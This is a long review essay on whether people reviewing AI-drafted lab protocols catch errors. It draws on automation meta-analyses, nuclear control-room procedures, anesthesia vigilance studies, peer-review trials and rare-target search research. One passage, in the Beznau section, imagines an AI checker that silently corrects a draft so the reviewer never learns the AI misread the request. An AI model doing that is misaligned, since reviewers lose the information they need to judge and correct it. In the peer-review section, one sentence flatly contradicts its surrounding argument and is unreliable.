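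The benefit is much better established than the costs. All four tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about .06 for performance after a breakdown and .10 for awareness, leaving only the routine benefit below the usual .05 threshold. Tau also measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large. An experiment with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1, so a small but statistically significant drop in performance counts as much as a large one.

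The breakdown figure applies less directly to protocol reviewers because it comes from experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. The laboratory equivalent is a scientist who has to write a PCR protocol from scratch because the AI system is offline. By contrast, a system that drafts a protocol with the wrong annealing temperature still appears to be working normally. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors, which are much closer to the mistakes reviewers make, as signs of poor situation awareness, and combined them with questionnaires and other tests of awareness. The −.294 figure is therefore more relevant to reviewers, but it is also the less certain of the two.

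### Is choosing the action the tipping point?

Onnasch, Wickens and their colleagues also looked for conditions that strengthened the trade-off. They singled out six experiments comparing automation that only gathered or analyzed information with automation that also chose an action. In these, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

Their explanation was that choosing an action yourself keeps you aware of the situation, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. This benefit disappears if automation makes the choice. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing actions wherever a person's ability to take over from the automation matters. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which the benefits of automation came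 without drawbacks.

On this account, an AI that writes a whole protocol automates too much. A scientist who has worked out that two primers melt at 60 °C and chosen to anneal them at 55 °C knows why, so 68 °C would look wrong at once, but one who has only read "68 °C" has to think of the objection unprompted.

The idea is plausible, but little evidence supports the −.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −.816 and −1. The same Berlin group ran both, and two of its members co-wrote the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis team also made this comparison only after seeing the overall results, which makes a chance pattern more likely.

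Kaber and Endsley had seen something similar in an earlier experiment, in which 30 students had to clear colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center. The students cleared the most boxes when they decided what to do and the computer carried it out. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped work out a strategy, even though nothing had failed. But the same line of work gives little support for the claim about awareness. In the meta-analysis, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) is one of two studies in which awareness rose with automation.

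None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with failures introduced on purpose, though process-control experiments suggest such practice can help. Clearer displays of what the automation was doing made no visible difference, but there were too few studies to rule out a benefit. Researchers have since tested such displays directly in nuclear simulators.

### Would trained operators have the same problem?

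Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), by two researchers who had spent many years on realistic simulator studies, argues that such results have little bearing on complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and those four show hardly any trade-off. With air traffic controllers, for example, the degree of automation did not affect any of the measures.

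They also doubted that the scales were useful to designers. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling that Jamieson attended, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

One of the four experiments, which tested airline pilots, fits their argument less well. The table of results shows only that the pilots did better in routine conditions with more automation. But the meta-analysis also describes this experiment as an example of the trade-off, with worse performance when the automation failed. The table probably omits that result because it covers only complete breakdowns.

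Jamieson and Skraaning had also run an experiment with real operators, with early results in their 2018 paper and the full study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear crews worked in a full-scale simulator with a computerized procedure system, software that guides operators through written instructions. They tested the plant's pressure relief system, sometimes by hand and sometimes with one of three degrees of automation, and had to cope with a valve that failed to close. More automation made no measurable difference to their workload or to how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

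Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and gave five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system went on working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the aid itself, for instance when it recommends a wrong step.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how well they handled the failure.
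- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- When asked directly, the operators said that they felt more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation.

The first objection matters most for protocol review. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment was like testing whether a scientist with a sound protocol can cope when the thermocycler breaks. We would not expect a good protocol to make that harder. A reviewer has to deal with a protocol that is itself wrong, and the experiment did not include that case.

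The small number of crews is only a partial objection. It could explain why the experiment found no harm, but not why awareness rose, an effect Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier described as large. The rise is meaningful only if the test measured awareness, and Wickens and colleagues make a reasonable case that it partly measured knowledge of the plant.

Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings, and they call its application to such settings an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with them that a higher degree of automation improves routine work on simple tasks, but see little evidence of even that benefit in complex workplaces. Novices probably do worse when they have to take over from a highly automated system, but nobody has shown convincingly whether experts do too.

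Most scientists who review protocols probably fall between the two groups. A new graduate student reviewing an unfamiliar cell-culture method is much like the students in the experiments. An experienced scientist reviewing a familiar PCR protocol knows the work well, as the nuclear crews did, but few laboratories have anything like a simulator for rehearsing failures.

### What operators do when the procedure system is wrong

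Nuclear plants have long written instructions for emergencies. A computerized version reads the plant's sensors, checks whether each step's condition holds, and shows the operator what to do next. The operator can accept or override that instruction. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler explain in *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures* that these systems differ in how much they automate, from displaying the text to selecting steps and controlling equipment.

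Nuclear procedure systems are the closest control-room parallel to protocol review, because a person has to decide whether a written step is right. The main difference is that engineers write and test nuclear procedures in advance, so wrong steps usually come from a failed sensor or from applying a rule too literally. An AI-written protocol may be new each time and can contain any kind of error.

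Good operators used their own judgment even when they had written instructions. In a study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers analyzed 38 simulated emergencies involving crews from two plants. They found a number of cases in which the procedures did not fully cover the situation, so operators assessed it and planned a response themselves.

Emilie Roth and John O'Hara looked for the same behavior when Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, introduced computerized emergency procedures. *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, their 2002 report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes crews training with the new system in a simulator. The shift supervisor worked through the procedure on a screen while other operators watched the control boards. The system was right in the large majority of scenarios. It was misleading in three, and all three crews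 noticed.

In the first case, a steam pipe had broken and emergency pumps were forcing water into the reactor. Before stopping the pumps, the crew had to check that one reading was "stable or increasing". It was falling slightly, but only because the plant was cooling as it should. The software applied the words literally and kept sending the crew back through the same steps. After two rounds, the shift engineer concluded from other displays that it was safe to stop the pumps. The crew talked it over, checked again and stopped them.

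The second case involved a small leak. The plant must not cool by more than 55 degrees in an hour. The software calculated that the average cooling over the previous hour was within this limit and recommended cooling the plant further. The operators at the boards saw that the current rate was already above 60 degrees an hour and knew that the emergency water was still lowering the temperature. They objected, and the crew overrode the system.

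In the third, a failed sensor made the software report a false emergency. The button that normally led to the next step now led to a different procedure, and the supervisor may have pressed it without noticing the change. The shift engineer knew all along that the emergency was false, but did not realize the crew had switched procedures until the fourth step, when the system called for an unnecessary injection of boron. The crew then left the procedure.

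Three out of three is encouraging but isn't a detection rate. The training instructor told Roth and O'Hara that other crews had faced the cooling problem and followed advice from the system that the instructor considered wrong. The training manager also knew of at least one crew that had followed the system when it was off track, but nobody counted how often this happened.

### Who noticed, and what they were looking at

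In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor using the procedure system noticed the problem. The supervisor was reading steps and calling out actions, while the others watched the plant and asked whether those actions made sense. Roth and O'Hara thought operators might accept a computer's assessment with too little thought, and that the findings were consistent with this. Three cases are too few to establish it, especially since the supervisors were new to the system and had a different job from everyone else.

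Operators generally saw no need to read the detailed sub-steps, because they assumed the software had handled the logic correctly. To check a conclusion, they compared it with the alarms or the control boards. That comparison may be a better habit than rereading the sub-steps, which would not have revealed the failed sensor because every step followed correctly from the false reading.

A laboratory reviewer can do something similar with the faulty PCR draft by checking the recipe table against the sample list and the annealing temperature against the primer data sheet. The reviewer has to find this independent evidence, whereas control-room operators always have it in front of them because instruments continuously monitor the running plant.

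In a fourth incident at the Beznau training, operators spotted a break in a steam line early and closed the valves that isolated it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time the computerized procedure reached the step that checked for such a break, everything looked normal, and the supervisor never learned that there had been one. An AI protocol checker that silently corrects a draft could leave a reviewer similarly uninformed. A reviewer who sees only the corrected version would not know that the AI had misread the request, and would have no reason to look for other signs of the misunderstanding.

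### Does the computer make operators too obedient?

Other studies suggest that people are less ready to reject a wrong step. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000), a review by O'Hara and colleagues, describes a 1988 evaluation by Blackman and Nelson in which operators tended to believe the computerized procedure even when it was wrong. The operators kept trying to carry out recommendations that equipment failures had made impossible. When the computer also selected the procedure, they reported thinking less and acting as "switch-turners".

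The same review covers a French evaluation of an early design that took operators through a flowchart one question at a time. The software highlighted answers that differed from its own. The design helped operators catch local mistakes but made it easy to lose sight of the overall process. Operators could find it hard to disagree with the system, especially when its instructions were very detailed. They sometimes restarted a procedure to work out how they had reached a point in it. The designers later fixed these problems, but AI-written protocols are often very detailed too.

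Computerized procedures also have clear benefits. Supervisors at Beznau said they worked faster and more accurately and had less to keep track of. In Sharolyn Converse's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995), eight teams of two licensed operators handled simulated accidents. They made about half as many errors with computerized procedures as with paper ones, but were slower to get started.

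That result is hard to interpret because Converse counted any departure from an ideal sequence of steps as an error, including looking ahead. Several operators said that the software made it harder to look ahead, so part of the improvement may only reflect that they could not skip forward. Protocol reviewers need to skip forward to find inconsistencies between distant steps.

Most of this research is old and has serious weaknesses. O'Hara and colleagues found that many studies gave too little detail to judge how widely their results applied, and that the better-documented ones had methodological problems. The observations at Beznau come from crews in their first training period with an unfinished system. Research continues, and *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) discusses how newer computerized procedures that adapt their automation might affect operators'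 reliability.

On balance, the nuclear studies suggest that experts can catch a wrong step if they understand the procedure's purpose and can check the step against something other than the procedure. They also show that some experts will follow the wrong step anyway.

The crews at Beznau had years of experience with paper procedures, which had made them work through the logic of each step themselves. Roth and O'Hara wondered whether operators who had only ever used the computerized version would understand the procedures well enough to catch its mistakes, but they had no such operators to test. Future protocol reviewers who start out as students with AI-written protocols would be in the same position as those operators.

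## What do studies of anesthetists show about staying alert during quiet work?

Anesthesia researchers have directly measured how quickly and how often experts notice that something is wrong, which the cases from Beznau could not show. They have also tested whether a small compulsory task keeps an expert paying attention, which matters for protocol review. In their studies, the task was writing down the patient's readings by hand.

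Anesthetists, who may be doctors or specialist nurses, keep patients unconscious and stable during surgery. They are busiest at induction, when they put the patient to sleep and usually insert a breathing tube, and at emergence, when they wake the patient. The maintenance phase in between can last for hours with little to do. Slagle and Weinger (2009), in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, cite early studies in which anesthetists had no visible clinical task for up to 40% of a routine case. They also describe a 1998 survey by Weinger in which most of the 57 anesthetists who responded were seldom bored, but almost 90% admitted to occasional "extreme" boredom.

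Serious problems are rare in anesthesia, and anesthetists often fail to notice them in time. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* (Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues, 2020), which presents a redesigned patient monitor, cites research that traced up to 80% of adverse events to poor situation awareness. The largest group of these errors, 42%, were failures to perceive something in the first place.

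Like anesthetists, scientists who review AI drafts that are usually sound need their expertise only occasionally. Computers have also taken over part of the anesthetist's job, first record keeping and more recently some of the dosing.

### Timing how long it takes to notice

Researchers can't rely on real emergencies to test alertness, so they add a harmless signal, called a probe, and time the anesthetist's response. Slagle and Weinger used a red light mounted among the patient monitors. An observer switched it on at random intervals of 7 to 15 minutes, and anesthetists spoke or gave a hand signal when they saw it.

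Loeb (1993), in *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, put a simulated value on the monitor during 60 operations and changed it from normal to abnormal 439 times. The eight residents (trainee doctors) in the study took 61 seconds on average to respond. They missed 16% of the changes, although each one stayed on the screen for five minutes.

In a later study of ten residents, Loeb had an observer record every glance at the monitor. The residents usually looked several times before they noticed the abnormal value, so a failure to look does not fully explain the delay. Ford and colleagues (2010), in *At-a-Glance Monitoring*, filmed anesthetists covertly because an observer's presence might have changed behavior in earlier studies. During maintenance, the anesthetists looked at the monitor only 5% of the time, in glances of one or two seconds. A second anesthesia provider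 in the room made no significant difference.

If reading a protocol is anything like this, evidence that a reviewer looked at "68 °C" is weak evidence that they checked it.

Different probes also seem to measure different things. In *APSF Grant Funds OR Vigilance Studies*, Loeb (1995) describes a study in which ten residents responded either when a meaningless number became 10 or when the patient's systolic blood pressure read 444. Response times to the meaningless number were related to how much the residents watched the monitor, while response times to the blood pressure were related to how busy they felt. Loeb concluded that signals with clinical meaning may be the better test of vigilance.

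Even so, anyone who reads a blood pressure of 444 will recognize it as wrong, but an annealing temperature of 68 °C is believable, and a missing control gives no signal. Probe times mainly reflect a person's spare attention rather than their knowledge.

### Busy periods were worse than quiet ones

Loeb's residents responded to the probes more slowly, and missed more of them, during induction than during maintenance, when little happens. Weinger, Herndon and Gaba (1997), in *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography on task distribution*, saw a similar pattern in 20 heart operations. Residents took 57 seconds to respond to an alarm light before the breathing tube was in, and 31 seconds afterwards.

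Extra tasks slowed responses further. The residents in the heart operations responded later while using ultrasound to examine the heart. *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction* summarizes another study by Weinger and others, in which anesthetists who were teaching took longer to notice the light during induction and emergence than those who were not.

Sato, Miyashita and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists*, tried to find the point at which anesthetists run out of mental capacity. In a simulator, 13 residents and nine board-certified anesthetists carried out a routine induction while adding pairs of two-digit numbers, with a new sum every five seconds. The sums did not significantly affect how well they did the induction. In another scenario, they did the sums while the simulated patient also developed a dangerously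 fast heart rhythm. The residents then got only 37% of the sums right, against 74% for the certified anesthetists, and averaged 2.7 out of 4 on the essential steps of the induction, while every certified anesthetist scored 4. Nobody faced the fast rhythm without the sums, so it is unclear how much the arithmetic contributed to the residents' lower induction scores.

On this evidence, a scientist who approves a draft between two cell-culture passages is a bigger concern than one who reads drafts in a quiet office. But the probes probably make quiet work look safer than it is, because people can stay alert for a light that comes on every ten minutes or so. Real faults are much rarer, and anesthetists aren't told to expect them.

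Slagle and Weinger observed 172 operations at two teaching hospitals in San Diego to learn what anesthetists do during quiet periods and whether it matters. They didn't tell the anesthetists that they were studying reading. Anesthetists read in 35% of the operations, always during the maintenance phase, and the material ranged from medical texts to novels. They responded to the light in about 28 seconds while reading, about 29 seconds at other times in the same operations, and about 27 seconds in operations where nobody read. While reading, they watched the monitors about as much as at other times but spent less time on record keeping and manual tasks.

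Slagle and Weinger suggest that reading may relieve boredom and could improve vigilance in some people. Their study can't establish this, because the anesthetists chose to read when they had little else to do. Response times also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 40 seconds, so a modest effect in either direction would have been hard to detect.

The reading result is also hard to apply to protocol review. An anesthetist who is reading a journal can still glance at a monitor and hear an alarm, but a reviewer can't read an email and a protocol at the same time. The result is more relevant to what reviewers do between drafts, when reading a magazine for a few minutes is probably harmless.

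### Did charting by hand keep anesthetists attentive?

Anesthetists have argued for more than a century about how to stay alert during quiet work. The surgeon Harvey Cushing helped devise the first anesthetic charts in the 1890s. Critics complained that keeping an elaborate record would take the anesthetist's mind off the patient, but Cushing insisted that "it keeps his mind on his job" (Davis, 2011, *Anesthesia Recordkeeping*).

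Researchers could test the question once computers could copy readings from the monitor into the chart. An anesthetist who charts by hand has to look at a value to write it down, so handwritten charting is roughly equivalent to forced engagement, which is any rule or interface that makes reviewers do mental work before they can approve something.

*Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* (Tse, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial at a Hong Kong hospital. Twenty anesthetists each took over the anesthesia for a simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes. Half charted by hand and half used an automatic system. At six set times, a nurse made a noise with the suction tubing, which in a real operation can mean the patient is losing blood. Both groups detected 56.7% of the noises. The automatic group rated their workload at 34.2 out of 100, compared with 46.7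 for the manual group, and had more complete records.

An experimenter also tested the anesthetists' situation awareness by phoning them during the operation with nine questions about the patient. The median score was 88.9% in both groups. Tse and colleagues call this result inconclusive because they calculated that the trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference of the size they were looking at.

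The same caution should apply to the suction noises, although Tse and colleagues treat that result as firmer. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 32.6 and 31.6 percentage points in groups of ten. The standard error of the difference between the groups is therefore

√(32.6² / 10 + 31.6² / 10) ≈ 14.4 points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points in favor of manual charting to 30 points against it. The trial could easily have missed a large benefit, or a large harm. The anesthetists were also used to automatic charts and had to relearn charting by hand, which may have held the manual group back.

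Weinger and colleagues had also compared the two kinds of charting in their heart operations. Allard, Dzwonczyk and colleagues (1995) made the same comparison in *Effect of automatic record keeping on vigilance and record keeping time*, as did Davis, Green and colleagues (2012) in *Anesthesia recordkeeping*, the journal version of Davis's dissertation. All three teams worked in real operating rooms.

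| Study | Who or what was compared | Test of attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinger and colleagues | 20 heart operations, with the charting method chosen at random | Time to notice an alarm light | No significant difference |
| Allard and colleagues | 66 operations, with a surprise test in 55 of them | Turn away from the monitors and recall eight current values | Wrong answers: 8.1% with manual charting, 11.6% with automatic (percentages from Davis); not significant |
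| Davis and colleagues | 214 nurse anesthetists at four hospitals, two using each method | Recall ten figures from the past half hour, such as the highest heart rate | No significant difference |

Davis and colleagues had by far the largest sample, but they compared hospitals that already used different methods, so other differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect. The average errors are also less informative because Davis counted high guesses as positive errors and low guesses as negative ones, so a guess 20 beats too high cancels out one 20 beats too low. A separate check found that the errors were about equally spread out in the groups, which is better evidence that recall was similar.

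Some of the nurse anesthetists also watched a film about the benefits and limitations of both charting methods. The film had no significant overall effect on their recall, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

A more basic problem is that automatic charting left anesthetists with much of the work, so these studies compared people who did a lot of charting with people who did slightly less. In the operations Allard and colleagues studied, record keeping took 14.1% of the time by hand and 12.4% with the automatic system, apparently because the system's badly designed controls used up the time it saved. In the Hong Kong trial, the share fell only from 33.7% to 26.0%.

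Loeb made a cleaner comparison by having a second anesthesiologist keep the chart in some operations. Davis reports that the nine residents in that study noticed a changed value about as often and as quickly whether or not they kept the chart themselves. Woods, Cook and Billings objected that a human assistant is a teammate to interact with, so the result might not apply when a computer keeps the chart.

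Charting by hand also prompted anesthetists to look at the patient's readings less than one might suppose. In 16 of the 20 heart operations, no one wrote on a paper chart before the breathing tube was in, the period when response times were slowest. Davis describes a 1989 study by Cook, McDonald and Nunziata that compared handwritten charts from 46 patients with the readings stored by an automatic blood pressure monitor. The monitor recorded a diastolic pressure above 110 on 33 occasions, but none of the handwritten charts contained a value that high. The anesthetists had presumably filled in some readings later from memory or smoothed out the extremes. A form that makes a reviewer copy out each quantity in an AI draft, or tick a box beside it, invites similar shortcuts.

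One older experiment found that automation made anesthetists slower to notice a problem. Davis describes how Kay and Neal (1986) blocked the earpieces residents could use to listen to patients, then timed how long the residents took to notice. Residents who measured blood pressure by hand took 58 seconds on average, and those with an automatic cuff took 108. Only 24% of the automatic group were using the earpiece, compared with 65% of the manual group.

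Measuring blood pressure by hand kept residents attentive, but charting apparently did not. This could be because measuring by hand requires listening for faint sounds and judging when they start and stop, while charting involves copying down a number. But people who measure by hand are already listening, so they may notice a silent earpiece sooner without being more alert in general.

Clerical work did not measurably improve anesthetists' attention in these mostly small studies. The studies did not test whether extra thinking would, because charting never required anesthetists to predict or explain a reading. For someone reviewing a laboratory protocol, retyping "400 µL" would be clerical work, whereas working out how much master mix 24 samples need would require thinking.

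### When the machine chooses the dose

Choosing a dose takes more judgment than recording a heart rate, so automatic dosing should better show what happens when a machine takes over some of the thinking. In closed-loop anesthesia, a controller tracks a measure of the patient's state, often an index of brain activity, and adjusts the flow of anesthetic to keep that measure near a target. Giri, Firdhos and Vida (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, describe the anesthetist's role as shifting from giving drugs by hand to overseeing the system and stepping in when necessary. The controller acts without waiting for approval, unlike an AI that drafts a protocol for a scientist to review.

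Automatic controllers are good at the routine work of adjusting the anesthetic dose. In the studies that Giri and colleagues compare, controllers kept the brain-activity index on target 75% to 89% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for anesthetists who set the dose themselves. One controller reduced manual adjustments from 22 per case to 8.

Supervising such a machine still takes expertise. Sedasys, a US system for sedating patients during routine endoscopy, could not deal with breathing problems, and its manufacturer eventually withdrew it. Giri and colleagues note that the staff who supervised it were not anesthesiologists and might not have known how to manage complications. Such a supervisor could notice a problem immediately but be unable to fix it.

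Giri and colleagues compare outcomes such as time on target, dosing accuracy, manual adjustments and complications. None of these measures how quickly an anesthetist notices that a controller has gone wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the patient seem more deeply asleep than they are, and the controller cuts the dose. An anesthetist who makes 8 adjustments instead of 22 has fewer chances to see how the patient responds, and might take longer to realize that the patient is waking up.

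Researchers could test this in a simulator by making the sensor drift slowly and timing how long anesthetists take to notice, with the controller on and with it off. This task would be closer to protocol review than watching for an alarm light is, because the machine's decision would be wrong while the numbers on the screen still looked normal.

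## Do findings about monitoring apply to reading a document?

Operators and anesthetists watch a process that keeps changing, but a protocol is complete before the reviewer opens it. At least four differences follow from this, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

| Watching a live process | Reviewing a protocol | Likely effect on misses |
|---|---|---|
| A signal may last only a moment | An error stays on the page | Fewer |
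| The process sets the pace | The reader sets the pace and can reread | Fewer, if the reader has time |
| Noticing a signal mostly takes perception | Noticing an error mostly takes knowledge and reasoning | More |
| Consequences often appear within minutes | Results may come weeks later or never | Probably more, because reviewers can't learn from their misses |

An error in a document stays on the page, so it must be easier to catch than one of Mackworth's double jumps, which an observer could miss by blinking. But Loeb's residents still missed 16% of the abnormal values on their monitors, even though each value stayed there for five minutes.

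Being able to set the pace helps reviewers only if they have time to slow down. A reviewer with 40 drafts waiting may not have time to reread any of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe giving groups of AI agents a research topic and letting them work for a few weeks. They estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who said AI saved them time spent over a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

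Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when finding them takes reasoning, as experts' modest scores on protocol tests suggest. The effect of slow feedback is harder to predict. A scientist who approves a cell-culture protocol with the wrong antibiotic concentration may not see the damage for weeks, and may then blame the cells and learn nothing about their own checking. Yet experiments on rare targets, described below, suggest that prompt feedback can also make people miss more targets.

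### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Peer reviewers for scientific journals also read a fixed text at their own pace and look for errors of reasoning. If those conditions were enough to prevent misses, these reviewers should miss few errors.

Findings about monitoring don't apply to reading a document. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference to the number they found, and neither did asking reviewers to sign their reports. The result for signing is discouraging for any laboratory that relies on a signature to make people read a protocol carefully.

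*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The trial involved 607 reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

Reviewers sometimes see errors that they don't report. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in one of the BMJ's tests recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. That seems a sensible use of an unpaid reviewer's time, but the test would have counted several misses because the reviewer didn't list every error.

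Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though. Reviewers who think a paper is worth publishing have good reason to list what needs fixing, but Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often detected biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

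Biased randomization is also a standard check in a medical trial. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Similarly, someone reviewing a protocol might always check for a no-template control but not notice that the primers amplify the wrong gene for the question.

The figure of a quarter to a third doesn't apply directly to protocols. Protocol reviewers should be better at finding errors, because a manuscript is usually longer than a PCR set-up, many of its faults are matters of judgment, and its reviewer won't have to run the experiment. But someone reading their fortieth clean draft in a row expects no faults, which may make them worse at finding errors than journal reviewers, who expect faults and had at least eight to find in each of these papers.

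### When the wrong number has an AI label

Journal trials can't show whether people check a machine's work differently from a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. That score was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the score came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, then asked them for their own grade.

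Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if the score was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points, or 14% more, if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, they estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average under the colleague label. When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

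The gap under the human label matters as much as the effect of the AI label. A teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would have had a gap of 3 points. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the score closed, on average, only a little over half of that gap, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting to four. Some probably had reasons for not grading by the count alone, since several commented that they consider a student's circumstances. Even so, a wrong number already on the page seems to have influenced teachers whoever had supposedly written it, and the AI label made this somewhat worse.

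*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a similar effect in real estate, where a manipulated listing price swayed experienced agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. Requarth notes that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether it changes their thinking without their noticing.

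Familiarity with technology didn't appear to protect the teachers. The AI label had a significant effect on teachers with high technological literacy, those under 51 and those with a master's degree or doctorate, but not on their counterparts. The differences between these groups are less certain than the overall result.

It is unclear why only harsh scores got this extra deference. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But they collected those opinions after the grading, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. Teachers may instead have deferred because a strict grade looks more rigorous. If so, a reviewer might be less likely to question an AI draft with an unnecessary wash or an overlong incubation than one that cuts either step short, though nobody has tested this with protocols.

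### What happens when errors are rare

The teachers saw one score, and it was wrong, whereas most AI drafts may contain no serious error. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

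People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in searches for letters, road hazards, cancers in mammograms and skin lesions. Professional experience doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and describes it as hard to reduce. Attempts to reduce it include planting extra targets so that targets are no longer rare.

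These experiments are more relevant to protocol review than Mackworth's clock is. In a typical one, the image stays on the screen and the person searches it before answering "present" or "absent". A reviewer likewise searches a fixed page and then approves or objects. So people can miss rare targets even when nothing moves. But the task is still mainly perceptual. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications, in which participants searched medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes or letters, and never had to find a mistake in a written procedure.

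### Failing to see an error or failing to object

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or because they become more reluctant to report one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these explanations.

In this theory, each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. For a protocol reviewer, we can call this evidence suspicion. Faulty protocols arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the levels overlap, because a sound protocol with an unusual enzyme can look wrong and a faulty one can look ordinary. The reviewer objects if suspicion exceeds a level called the criterion or threshold. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the protocol is faulty and whether the reviewer objects.

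| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol has a serious error | Hit | Miss |
| Protocol is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

("Correct rejection" means correctly rejecting the idea that there is an error, so in protocol review it is an approval.)

Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound protocols, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

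*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer with a *d′* of 0 can't distinguish faulty protocols from sound ones at all.

The hit rate can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the threshold has risen. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a higher threshold lowers both. They add that the two causes can't be distinguished if false alarms are close to zero from the start. A laboratory that counts only the errors its reviewers catch can't tell which has changed, so it should also record how often they question something that turns out to be correct.

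ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review, summarizes the BMJ trial of reviewer training as finding that trained reviewers identified more major errors than untrained ones, though the benefit had gone six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have become better at recognizing errors or just more willing to complain. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts*, a small study of university students, gives a clearer result. After a one-semester writing course, the students found more local errors and wrongly marked correct text much less often, which indicates that they had become better at telling errors from correct text. They didn't improve at finding problems that ran through the whole text, and a mismatch between distant protocol steps is more like those problems than like a local error.

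Most of the evidence suggests that people have a higher threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues compared searches in which 1% to 30% of the displays contained a target with searches in which about half did. Across 62 comparisons, people's threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity, or how well people could tell whether a target was present, was 0.13 and not statistically significant. The size of the threshold effect is less certain than its existence, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

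The threshold rose more in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "absent" answers leads people to expect no target. In one set of experiments they describe, both novices and experts looking for cancerous blood cells raised their thresholds only when they received feedback.

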